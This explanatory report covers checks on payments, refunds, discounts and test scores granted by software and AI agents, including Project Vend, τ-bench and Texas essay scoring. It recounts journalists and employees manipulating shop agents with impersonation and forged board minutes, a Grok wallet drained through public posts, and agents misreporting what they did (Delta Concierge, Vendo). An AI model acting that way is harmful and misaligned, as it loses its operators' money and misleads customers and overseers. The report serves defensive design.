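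A robust score avoids this by using medians, which one extreme value hardly affects:

score = |x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here x is the payment being tested, and the median is the middle payment when all are sorted by size. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the payments' distances from that middle value, whether above or below it. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) recommends flagging scores above 3.5.

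Take nine invented credits, of which the last should have been $20:

| Credit | Distance from median ($20) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 8 | 1.3 |
| $15 | 5 | 0.8 |
| $18 | 2 | 0.3 |
| $19 | 1 | 0.2 |
| $20 | 0 | 0 |
| $22 | 2 | 0.3 |
| $24 | 4 | 0.7 |
| $27 | 7 | 1.2 |
| $200 | 180 | 30.4 |

In order, the distances are 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 180, so the MAD is 4. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 5.93, and 180 divided by 5.93 is 30.4, far above the threshold. The ordinary z-score of the $200 credit is 2.66, below the common threshold of 3. A larger error would hardly raise it, because Iglewicz and Hoaglin cite a proof that no z-score in a sample of n values can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.67 for nine values. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give a similar example with a misplaced decimal point in one of five measurements. The faulty value has a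 z-score of 1.79 and a robust score of 1,277.5.

The score works only if most of the comparison data are correct, because medians withstand errors in up to about half of the values. All 249 of Bithumb's payouts were wrong, so most of them could have looked normal if the system had compared them only with each other. To catch the error, it would have had to compare them with payouts from earlier promotions.

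The formula also fails when more than half of the payments are identical, as with a standard $20 credit. The MAD is then zero, and the formula divides by it. In that case, a program can check whether each credit is $20.

### Skewed amounts and gradual abuse

Payments are often skewed, with many small amounts and a few large ones. Suppose a shop correctly refunds $5, $5, $6, $7, $8, $10, $15, $40 and $80. The median is $8 and the MAD is $3, so the $40 refund scores 7.2 and the $80 refund scores 16.2, and both are false alarms. The factor 1.4826 contributes to the problem because it is based on a bell curve. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), which compares methods for battery data, warns that using this factor on other distributions can make detection inaccurate.

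A common remedy is to score the logarithms of the amounts, which compares payments by ratio. In the example, the scores fall to 2.3 and 3.3, and both refunds pass. But the threshold also rises to about $92, so a $90 refund to someone owed $8 would pass too. Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that a well-chosen transformation can hide real outliers, and they prefer transformations that make sense for the data.

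The software package *RobPy* (2024) includes another remedy, the adjusted boxplot. An ordinary boxplot flags values that lie more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) above the upper quartile. For data with a long upper tail, the adjusted version multiplies that distance by e to the power of 3MC, where MC measures skewness and equals zero for symmetric data. An MC of 0.5 raises the limit from 1.5 to about 6.7 interquartile ranges. This also reduces false alarms but misses more wrongful grants.

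Dividing the payments into groups first is better where possible. An $80 refund is ordinary on an $80 order but wrong on an $8 order, whatever other customers received. Scoring each refund as a share of the order price removes much of the skew without raising the limit for small orders.

Gradual abuse defeats the score in a different way. Suppose customers learn to argue with an agent and its typical credit grows by 2 percent a day. After 35 days it has doubled, but if the software compares each credit with those of the past week, none stands out because the median has been rising too.

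The comparison should therefore include a fixed period whose payments people have checked. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tests methods for finding slow changes. One of its detectors similarly compares a running average with a baseline from before the change, and it can be set to raise an alarm only after several consecutive readings exceed the threshold. A fixed baseline becomes outdated as prices rise, so people need to check a new one from time to time.

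Averages also reveal shifts too small to see in single payments. With a typical spread of $5.93, as in the first example, a credit that is $2 too high scores only 0.3. But the average of 100 independent credits typically varies by only about 59 cents, so a $2 rise in that average is more than three times the usual variation. Monitoring can also cover the whole distribution of values, which is especially useful for test scores.

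### Small payments that pass every rule

None of these checks will reliably find a large number of small, ordinary-looking wrongful grants. Suppose that 2,000 people each obtain one undeserved $20 credit from a service that issues 360,000 credits a month. The loss is $40,000, as much as Lobstar Wilde's recipient reportedly realised. Each credit is in the right currency, below the cap, equal to the amount requested and a tiny share of the balance. If $20 is the median, each also has an outlier score of zero. No customer exceeds a personal limit, and the undeserved credits account for fewer than three of the 500 issued in an average hour. The ledger also reconciles, because the company did issue the credits.

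Finding the wrongful credits requires evidence about the claim itself, such as the delivery time. A random audit helps if the auditors can see that evidence. In this example, a sample of 100 credits has a 43 percent chance of including at least one wrongful credit, and a sample of 500 has a 94 percent chance.

Investigating a large error can also uncover smaller ones. Iglewicz and Hoaglin call outliers "the tip of the iceberg" because finding their cause often reveals other bad values that had looked normal. In one of their invented examples, a single measurement of 17.64 stands out among 20 values near 7.5. Investigating it reveals a wrongly set instrument and three other errors that nobody had suspected. If a company finds that particular wording led to a $200 credit, it should search for every credit that followed the same wording, including those for $20.

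### Who may order a payment

Bankrbot's transfer needed a check on authority as well as amount. A cap would have reduced the loss, but the attacker could have made repeated transfers at the limit. CryptoSlate recommends a separate policy layer, much like the AWS engine, to check the recipient, token, amount and timing of each transfer. The account's owner would then give fresh confirmation outside the public conversation.

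A customer can request a payment and the agent can draft it, but only a written policy or a person at the paying company can authorise it. The payment software should accept authorisation only through a channel that neither the customer nor the agent can write to. It should treat any other input, including another AI's output, as a request.

One such control is an allowlist, a list of approved recipients, which would have stopped the transfer to the attacker as long as nobody could add a recipient through the same public posts. It suits a company that refunds customers to the card they paid with, but not an agent like Lobstar Wilde, which regularly gave tokens to strangers. The owner of that kind of agent can give it a separate wallet with a small budget. Pash's agent started with $50,000, and the memecoin then added several hundred thousand dollars on paper, though nobody had decided that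 the agent should control that much. Software could have moved incoming tokens above a set limit to a wallet the agent couldn't use.

Optional controls are of little use when nobody is responsible for the account. Bankr's documentation describes a read-only mode and recipient allowlists, and the company lets account owners switch off payments triggered by replies on X. Grok's wallet had no administrator at xAI to use these controls. It would be safer to keep payments off by default until an identified owner enables them. CryptoSlate reports that Grok's wallet had gained wider transfer privileges before the attack, and it recommends a separate review whenever a wallet gains new powers.

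Bithumb also failed to separate the two kinds of authority. Its employees could pay out bitcoin without a supervisor's approval, according to a Bank of Korea report quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident*. Bithumb has promised at least two levels of approval, and the FSC will require a third-party cross-check, with more approvals for larger sums.

A second approver cannot catch an error that the screen does not show. Anyone who expected a prize of 620,000 won and saw only "620,000" would have approved the payment. The screen should show the unit, the value in won and the approved budget next to each other. The software should calculate the value in won, because if the approval level depended on the typed number, 620,000 bitcoin would count as a small payment.

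Bithumb lost its approval step and Bankr lost its block on Grok when the companies changed their software. A company can guard against this with test payments that should fail, such as one in the wrong currency, one far above the cap and one ordered by an account with no authority. It should run these tests on every update and withhold the update if any payment goes through.

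## Discounts and refunds: the shop run by Claude

A shop can give away money by cutting a price, handing over goods for free or issuing store credit, and a rule that checks only outgoing payments will miss all three. An AI agent did all three in Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office.

### People approved purchases, not discounts

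Anthropic set up the shop in early 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. It consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and used Slack to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon's staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how customers tricked an agent at one of the seven vending machines that Andon had installed at AI and related companies. The agents there saw only the names of Slack users, so some customers copied an Andon employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to complete any purchase of stock.

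Discounts and free items had no such checkpoint. In phase one, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, customers talked Claudius into numerous discount codes, and other customers cited those discounts to get their own quoted prices reduced. Claudius also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one employee questioned this, Claudius announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The shop would have lost no money on these new offers if the checkout had stopped accepting codes.

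### A second agent to approve requests

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes phase two, in which the shop gained a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. The CEO agent told Claudius in a chat message that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could leave a margin below 50 percent. Anthropic does not mention any software that enforced these rules.

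The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items halved. The CEO agent denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight for each one it denied, which implies more than 800 approvals. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Many of the requests may have been reasonable, so an approval rate of 89 percent does not prove bad judgement. But Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of the CEO agent.

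Anthropic's explanation is that both agents were the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. For example, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends first measuring how independent a trained tester is. An invented example shows why. If an agent wrongly accepts 100 of 1,000 unjustified requests, a reviewer that also misses 10 percent, but independently, would let 10 of those through. A reviewer that makes exactly the same mistakes as the agent would let all 100 through and double the running cost. To measure the overlap, a company can give the agent and the reviewer requests that people have already judged unjustified and count how many both accept.

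This is an argument against a reviewer with the same weaknesses, not against automated review in general. An automated classifier outperformed human approvers in another setting, discussed under the cost of review.

### How a limit on discounts moves the loss

A customer who cannot get a discount can ask for a refund or a credit instead, and an agent that is under pressure to stop discounting but still inclined to please can easily agree. The table starts with invented numbers and values and applies the changes that Anthropic reported.

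| Benefit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts, $5 each | 100 ($500) | 20 ($100) |
| Free items, $10 each | 20 ($200) | 10 ($100) |
| Refunds, $20 each | 10 ($200) | 30 ($600) |
| Store credits, $15 each | 10 ($150) | 20 ($300) |
| Total | $1,050 | $1,100 |

The agents made slightly more grants in total than before, though a manager who tracked only discounts would have seen a great success. Anthropic reported the number of grants but not their value, so the total value could have risen or fallen. The shop was also selling more, and in more places, so customers may have been owed some of the additional refunds.

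The benefit can also change form within a single conversation. Andon Labs describes a "Happy Hour" in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold $50 of store credit for $1. One customer bought $50,000 of credit this way, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 price out of that credit. The deal took 98 percent off, but a limit on discounts would not have applied because no product's price changed. The agent later asked Andon for guidance and cancelled the Happy Hour orders.

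The figure to validate is therefore the total value given to each customer. One way to calculate it is to add the cost of the goods the customer kept, the cash refunded and the credit issued, then subtract what the customer paid. Credit the customer spends counts as payment, which avoids counting the same benefit twice. The Happy Hour customer received $50,000 in credit and paid $1,000 of it back, which leaves $49,000, the loss Andon reported.

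This sum also separates most proper refunds from gifts. A customer who pays $20 for something that never arrives and gets $20 back has a total of zero. If the customer gets the $20 back but keeps goods that cost the shop $10, the total is $10. That refund might still be correct, for example if the goods arrived broken, so a positive total is a reason to review the case, not proof of a wrongful grant.

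The calculation should use the supplier's price, since an agent that sets its own prices can cut them to zero and record no discount. It should also cover a short period, or the profit from a regular customer's past purchases will offset a large gift. Caps like those suggested for token transfers can then apply to this total instead of to each kind of benefit. The shop also needs a total across all customers, because per-customer caps would miss a giveaway in which each person gets only a few dollars.

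### What made the shop more profitable

Anthropic counts required procedures among the most effective changes it made. In phase one, Claudius tended to answer a product request immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools first. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

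Two other changes reduced the shop's risk of losing money. The inventory system always displayed what the shop had paid for each item, which made it easier for Claudius to avoid selling at a loss. A new tool created payment links, so Claudius could collect the money before ordering. Payment in advance protects the shop against customers who ask for special orders and never pay, but not against prices that are too low.

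By the later part of phase two, the shop had largely eliminated weeks with a negative profit margin. Anthropic kept making several changes at once, replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, rewriting the instructions and adding a separate agent for custom merchandise, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so a drop in discounts could reflect fewer attempts as well as better refusals. To tell these apart, a company would have to replay the same requests against the old and new versions.

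### A newsroom tests both versions

Anthropic took the shop to the *Wall Street Journal* partly because its own staff had lost interest. Nearly 70 journalists there could try to manipulate it. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, describes three weeks of trading that began with a balance of $1,000.

The first version, on Sonnet 3.7, refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" while only a few people were talking to it. Once the larger group joined, one reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it to announce a two-hour period in which everything was free. When a colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them away (the newsroom later returned the PlayStation). The shop ended more than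 $1,000 in the red.

In this version, Stern had to approve each purchase, and she evidently approved the PlayStation. Because she was there to report on what the agent would do, her approval is weak evidence of how a manager with a budget to protect would have acted.

The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, included the CEO agent and could place orders of up to $80 without human approval. It resisted at first, but then the same reporter produced a forged company charter and minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the CEO agent's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius warned that the minutes looked fabricated. The CEO agent demanded confirmation from named staff, but it accepted the minutes after the two agents discussed them further, and everything was free again.

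The agents had recognised the fraud and asked for the right evidence, but they failed because further argument could still change the decision. The forged minutes would have had no effect if the software had changed the CEO agent's authority only on an instruction from Andon's administrative account. The $80 limit applied only to buying stock, so it did not stop the agents from giving stock away.

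Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as the conversation history filled the model's working memory. Anthropic's Logan Graham told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions the company sells.

### Larger shops in 2026

Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon has since given a Claude-based agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna, having forgotten the policy it had written, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report by the local news site SFGate that the store was losing money fast.

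The office vending machine has apparently done better. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June that it had become "a bit boring" after six months and that he doubted humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Andon also let about 25 *Fortune* journalists test a purchasing agent named Vendo. One of them sent a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior colleagues, and Vendo rejected it. This result is better than the newsroom's, but it comes from a single letter rather than weeks of pressure.

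Anthropic now also offers retailers ready-made code for agents that manage inventory and pricing. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet*, the code includes no checkout or payment protocol. Each retailer or its payment partner must therefore build the limits that the experimental shops lacked.

### Measuring how reliably an agent follows a policy

A handful of shops is too few to estimate an error rate, so researchers use simulated customers, most often in the τ-bench family of tests. The first of these, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), has 115 tasks at an online retailer and 50 at an airline. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange a lamp.

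Each task has only one correct outcome under the policy. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches that outcome exactly and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. An agent fails if it refunds the wrong item or refuses a return that the policy allows. But the check can miss a breach of procedure. An agent may still pass if it issues the right return without first getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires.

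The simulated tools enforce some rules and leave others to the agent. They reject a payment method that is not on the customer's profile, but the agent must work out the free baggage allowance from membership tier and cabin and enter how many bags the customer pays for. A mistake gives away a bag or charges for one that should be free. Without the written policy, the success rate of GPT-4o, then the best model tested, fell from 33 to 11 percent on airline tasks but only from 61 to 57 percent on retail tasks. The retail rules are close to common sense, so a good retail score is weak evidence that an agent follows its written policy. A company should test its agent on rules that a sensible person would not guess.

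Success in one attempt says little about a service that handles the same request every day. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k repeated trials of a task, averaged across tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With 8 successes in 10 trials, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 62 percent. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, still uses the same formula.

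If an agent correctly refuses an improper request 95 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses eight attempts in a row is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66 percent. A customer who tries eight times therefore has about a 34 percent chance of getting a wrongful grant. Real customers can also learn from each refusal, which makes their later attempts more likely to succeed.

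An agent can also average 95 percent by always succeeding on 95 percent of tasks and always failing on the other 5 percent, in which case its pass^8 is 95 percent. GPT-4o fell between these extremes. If every retail task were equally hard, its 61 percent success rate would give a pass^8 of 2 percent, but the measured figure was just under 25 percent. If an agent always fails on a few request types, a company can send those to a person, but scattered failures call for a validator on every grant.

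### Newer models and customers with the same name

Later tests in the family are harder. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that in τ²-bench, the simulated customer can also use tools and change the shared records. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether an AI can build a service agent from a company's scattered records. In one of its invented companies, the steps for handling a missing rebate exist only in a meeting recording.

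A validator needs the policy as much as the agent does. *Veritas* (2026) tested this on a τ²-bench task in which an airline agent correctly gave a customer one free bag. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote a program to check the result without seeing the airline's policy. The program looked for the allowance in the database, found evidence suggesting it was zero and failed the booking. With access to a library of airline rules, Claude Code wrote a checker that passed the booking.

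*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 87 of the original retail tasks. The models completed about 65 percent of the tasks in single attempts, so the rate for eight successes in a row would be lower. The paper also cites CAR-bench, another 2026 test, on which leading models had a consistent success rate below 50 percent when a request was ambiguous.

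The researchers then added a second customer with the same name and postal code. The benchmark's search tool returns only the first match and doesn't indicate that there are others. When the wrong customer came first, the 13 models changed that person's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models, which the researchers tested on 40 tasks, did so in about one in five. Such an error can send a refund to a stranger instead of the real customer.

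The newest models made mistakes when the tool's output gave them no reason to look further, but they were not careless in general. In separate tasks where the search reported a second match, they always opened the other record and never acted on a guess.

Changing the tool worked better than relying on the model. In the best design, the search required a street address and returned no account until the address matched. When customers were truthful and knew their street, the agent could not write to the other account, and the completion rate stayed within a point of the rate when there was only one customer. Showing the agent every match was worse, because the agent then often revealed the other customer's details. A neighbour may know the address, so the street check does not prove identity and the company still needs a login. The $5 MacBooks had a similar cause, and an account number next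 to each Slack name would have exposed the impostor.

τ-bench also leaves out most of what the journalists did. Yao and colleagues stopped each task after 30 agent actions, whereas one reporter alone exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius. A company that expects persistent customers should add long, adversarial conversations to its tests.

### Comparing the record with the reply

Even an agent that understands a request can do one thing and report another. In August 2026 a Delta Air Lines passenger, Colleen McCarthy, complained that the airline's AI assistant, Delta Concierge, had done this. According to her posts, as reported by the travel blog View from the Wing (2026), she asked it to cancel her flight from New York to Los Angeles and keep the return. It replied that the return flight "remains booked", but the refund confirmation she posted listed both flights and a refund of all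 32,400 miles and $11.20 in taxes. She said customer service would not restore the trip and expected her to pay almost twice as much for a one-way ticket home.

The blog's author suspects that Concierge cancelled the whole ticket and then described what the customer had asked for, without checking what the system had done. The post does not include an explanation from Delta.

A read-back would have caught the mismatch, whatever caused it. Before the tool call, the software stores the result the customer confirmed, with the outbound flight cancelled and the return still booked. After the call, it fetches the reservation again from the booking system and compares the two. It then writes the confirmation from the fetched record, so the customer sees which flights the system has cancelled. If the record differs from the stored result, the software withholds the agent's reply and alerts a person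 at once.

The comparison must use the system's own record, not the agent's notes. In the *Fortune* test, Vendo noted that it had obtained items when it had not, so a check against those notes would have found nothing wrong. Andon Labs also reports that agents gave customers false information about special orders, sometimes because they had not used a tool to verify it.

A read-back happens after the action, when it may be too late to undo a mistake. View from the Wing mentions a human agent at Virgin Atlantic who cancelled a reader's award seat without permission, and the seat did not become available again. For changes that are hard to reverse, the software should first get a preview of the remaining flights and any new price from the booking system, and show it to the customer for approval.

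A read-back also doesn't check whether a grant was justified. The sale of $50,000 in store credit would have passed that check, because the agent told the customer exactly what it had given him.

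## Test scores: automated essay marking in Texas and Massachusetts

Texas and Massachusetts use software to mark essays in their state school tests. Each engine is a scoring model that takes a finished text and returns a number. It cannot hold a conversation or move money, but its marks count as grants because they can decide whether a student graduates or has to take remedial English. In both states, people mark some of the essays again. Texas has published the results for 9.69 million answers, far more grants than in any of the earlier cases.

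Texas introduced its marking engine in December 2023, after redesigning its test, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), to include more writing. The state estimates that marking everything by hand would cost $15 million to $20 million more a year, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). The state also insists that the engine is not AI in the sense that ChatGPT is, but Walter Stroup, a former education professor at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that it learns from marked examples, as other machine learning does.

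### Which answers people read

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and language arts tests, describes the design. Each test had two short answers and one essay. Two readers each give the essay up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar, for a combined score out of 10. The engine imitates this with two models, one for each reader.

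The engine scores every answer. Under fixed rules, answers that are blank, mostly Spanish, mostly copied or too short (fewer than nine words for an essay) get zero, and no person reads them. The software sends people a random sample of about 10 percent of the rest, plus any with unusual features or in the lowest tenth of the engine's confidence. If a person marks an answer, that mark is final.

In spring 2024, human readers marked 28.2 percent of all answers, more than half of them because the engine had low confidence in its score. These low-confidence answers made up about 16 percent of the total rather than 10 percent because Cambium Assessment, the contractor that built the engine, used two versions of it and sent an answer to a reader if either version had low confidence. Cambium trained the first version on answers from earlier tests. A few days after testing closed, it trained the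 second on some of the readers' marks from the random sample and rescored all the answers.

The cut-off for low confidence comes from a calibration sample, so the share of live answers below it can change. If each version had flagged a tenth of the essays, the two together could have flagged at most 20 percent, but they flagged 24.3 percent of seventh-grade essays. This suggests that the live essays differed from the calibration essays. A company can track this share daily without human marking, and a rise can be an early sign that its agent is handling unfamiliar cases.

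### Confidence and unusual scores

A confidence value estimates how likely the engine's mark is to match the final human mark. To calculate it, Cambium takes answers held back from training and records a 1 where the two marks match and a 0 where they don't. It then fits a probit regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The inputs describe the pattern of the scoring models' outputs.

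As an invented example, if the models put a 90 percent probability on a score of 4, that score is probably right. If they put 45 percent on a 4 and 40 percent on a 5, the engine still reports a 4, but a human reader could easily choose a 5. Low-confidence answers often fall on the border between two scores, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

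For each essay, Cambium calculates one confidence value for the ideas mark and another for the conventions mark, puts them on a common scale and adds them. High confidence in the conventions mark can therefore offset low confidence in the ideas mark, and an essay with one doubtful mark may not be reviewed. A system that grants several things at once, such as a refund and a credit, would do better to send the case to a person if confidence in any one of them is low.

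The "unusual scores" code, which does not depend on the confidence model, flags an essay if the engine's two models give marks more than one point apart or if a very short essay gets more than the minimum. Experts who read these essays gave zero for ideas to only 8 percent of them in third grade but 48 percent in sixth grade, so no automatic rule could have replaced the experts. On almost every question, however, readers gave zero to at least 99 percent of the answers made up largely of words that were not in the engine's training data. Cambium suggests that people could stop reading these answers, though it would still be sensible to keep sampling a few.

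There is no equivalent code for a long essay that gets zero. That zero may be a wrongful refusal, and a teacher in Massachusetts found one in 2025.

### Zeros that nobody reads

In spring 2024 the fixed rules gave zero to about 10 percent of essays, some 320,000 in all. In third grade the share was nearly 16 percent. The random sample includes only answers that pass these rules, so it cannot show whether the zeros were right. The Texas Education Agency's 2023 description suggested that answers with such codes go to trained scorers, but the technical report shows that six of the nine codes do not lead to any human reading.

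Most of these zeros are surely correct, since hardly anyone can develop an idea in eight words. The rule on copying is more debatable, because it applies when 80 percent of an essay matches the passage or the question, and the remaining fifth of a long essay could contain an argument. Reading a few hundred of the essays that scored zero would take little effort (the section on prescriptions explains what error rate a sample with no errors can rule out).

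Another part of the test shows that simple marking rules can deny credit to many students. The Texas Tribune reports that about 27,200 students received extra credit in 2026 after experts reviewed typed answers of a word or phrase. The scoring engine had not marked any of these answers. A spokesperson gave the example of a student who types "ferst" where the answer key requires "first".

### Blind marking and daily reports

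Readers score essays without seeing the engine's score. If they saw that the engine had proposed a 4, they might accept it for any essay close to a 4, and the agreement rate would partly measure how readily they defer to the engine. Blind scores are also more useful for training the next version of the engine.

A reviewer at a checkpoint has to see the proposed grant to approve it, but an auditor does not. A company that audits $20 credits could show the auditor the complaint and the order record, ask what the correct amount was, and only then reveal what the agent granted.

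Two people read every essay sent for human scoring. If their marks for ideas or conventions differ by more than one point, an expert decides. A quarter of the short answers also get a second reading. These double readings show how often human scorers agree, which is the fairest standard for judging the engine.

During testing, the agency received four reports a day. One listed how many answers were sent to human readers and why. Another compared the engine's scores with readers' scores on the random sample, the only group that represents answers in general. The other two showed how often the engine and readers agreed for each routing reason and on low-confidence answers, where agreement should be lower. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that if the engine stops matching human scores well enough, scoring pauses, Cambium reprograms the engine and all affected answers get new scores.

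This monitoring can go only as fast as human readers mark the essays. When Cambium retrained the tenth-grade essay model, it had usable human marks for only 2,515 of the 41,233 essays in the random sample, and the report lists faster human marking as an area for improvement.

### Three measures of agreement

Exact agreement is the percentage of answers on which two markers give the same score. Texas allows the engine's agreement with the final human score to be up to 5.25 percentage points lower than the agreement between two readers.

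Exact agreement treats a one-point difference like a five-point difference. Quadratic weighted kappa corrects this by squaring the differences:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a reader gives four essays 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the engine gives them 0, 2, 5 and 5. The squared differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. The average expected by chance comes from pairing every human score with every engine score. Across those 16 pairs it is 9.5, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/9.5, or 0.95, although the reader and the engine agree exactly on only half the essays. Texas requires a kappa of at least 0.70 for essay scores. For short answers, the engine's kappa with a reader can be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two readers.

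The standardised mean difference shows whether the engine is harsher or more generous than people on average:

difference = (average human score − average engine score) / standard deviation of the scores

Texas accepts a difference between the engine's and readers' average scores of up to 0.15 standard deviations in either direction. For third-grade conventions, readers averaged 1.54 and the engine 1.39. With a standard deviation of 1.43, the engine was harsher by 0.10 standard deviations, which is within the limit. Even a small, steady bias like this matters when a school averages hundreds of essays, because averaging largely cancels random errors but not a bias. Xiao (2026), in *New Publication*, summarises research with Richard Patz and Mark Wilson in which systematic bias among raters caused more of the error in mixed human and machine scoring than random inconsistency in the machine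 did.

### Results from spring 2024

Every question met the state's criteria on the random sample. For essays, the engine's mark for ideas or conventions matched the final human mark exactly only 49 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the grade, while kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. The marks differed by at least two points in 7 to 13 percent of cases. Texas sets no minimum for exact agreement on these marks because it has no comparable figure for agreement between two human readers.

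The random sample contained about 30,000 to 47,000 answers per question. A sample of 1,000 would usually be enough to estimate the overall agreement rate to within three percentage points, but the larger sample makes it possible to check groups of students separately. The essay engine met the criteria for every group, except on one tenth-grade short answer, where it fell slightly short for boys and for students still learning English. The sample slightly overstates the engine's performance, because roughly an eighth of its essays had helped to train the final version.

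The next table compares exact agreement, averaged across questions, in the random sample and among the low-confidence answers. The essay rows use marks from a single reader or model, because only those allow a comparison with agreement between people.

| Who agrees | Random sample | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: engine and final human score | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Short answers: two readers | 84.8% | 78.9% |
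| Essays: one model and one reader | 68.5% | 53.8% |
| Essays: two readers | 66.5% | 54.9% |

Confidence-based routing worked well for short answers because it found cases where human review helps. People disagreed with the engine on 27.5 percent of the low-confidence answers, compared with 12.9 percent of the random sample, so a human reading was more than twice as likely to correct a mark. In the random sample, the engine matched human scores slightly better than readers matched each other, but it did clearly worse than readers on low-confidence answers.

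The benefit is less clear for essays. The engine did much worse on the low-confidence essays, but so did people, who agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. Sending these essays to people still has some value, because two readers and sometimes an expert contribute to the final score, but another pair of readers might well have given a different score. Any organisation that routes cases by confidence should also measure agreement between reviewers. If reviewers also disagree, a clearer policy may help more than additional reviewers.

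### Watching the whole distribution

An average can look right while many individual marks are wrong. On the fifth-grade essay, readers gave 47 percent of students in the random sample a zero for ideas, while the engine gave 38 percent a zero. The engine also gave slightly fewer high marks. These errors cancelled out, so the standardised mean difference was −0.01, close to the ideal of zero.

Comparing the full distributions of marks shows the problem. The difference between them is half the sum of the gaps between the human and engine percentages at each possible mark. For fifth-grade ideas the difference is about 12 percentage points, so at least that share of the engine's marks would have to change for the distributions to match. For seventh-grade ideas it is 4 points. This check doesn't require human and engine scores for the same essays, so a company can also use it to compare this week's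 credits with credits from a period that people have checked.

Top scores deserve a separate check. In a sample of 29,625 third graders, human readers gave full marks for conventions to 16 percent and the engine to 9 percent, a gap of about 2,000 students. The engine's results were still within the limit set for average scores.

An odd score distribution can have causes other than the marking engine. No third-grader received full credit for the essay in 2026, according to *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, a report by the teachers' association ATPE. Human marks are final for at least a quarter of answers, so human readers cannot have given anyone full credit either. A difficult question or a strict marking guide seems a likelier cause than the engine alone.

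### What happened when districts asked for a second look

A school district can ask to have a person rescore an answer. The district pays $50 per test if the score stays the same and nothing if it rises. The agency does not lower scores in these reviews, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Requests about reading tests rose from 21,620 in 2025 to 64,489 in 2026, and more than 13,300 of the 2026 requests led to a higher score.

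Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 35 percent received higher scores. A year later it submitted more than 5,100, and almost the same share went up. At one Dallas high school, seven students went from failing English to passing, which let one of them stay in an athletics class with the basketball team and others avoid remedial lessons.

Arlington, near Dallas, submitted 4,370 requests in 2025. Arlington ISD (2025) reported that scores rose for 935 students, of whom 616 reached a higher performance level and 39 met a graduation requirement. Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* reports that an error at the state agency kept these changes out of Texas's A-to-F school ratings. After an appeal, six schools moved up a letter grade, one of them from F to D, although the district's overall score rose only from 76 to 77. Low ratings matter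 because the state can replace a district's elected board after several years of poor results.

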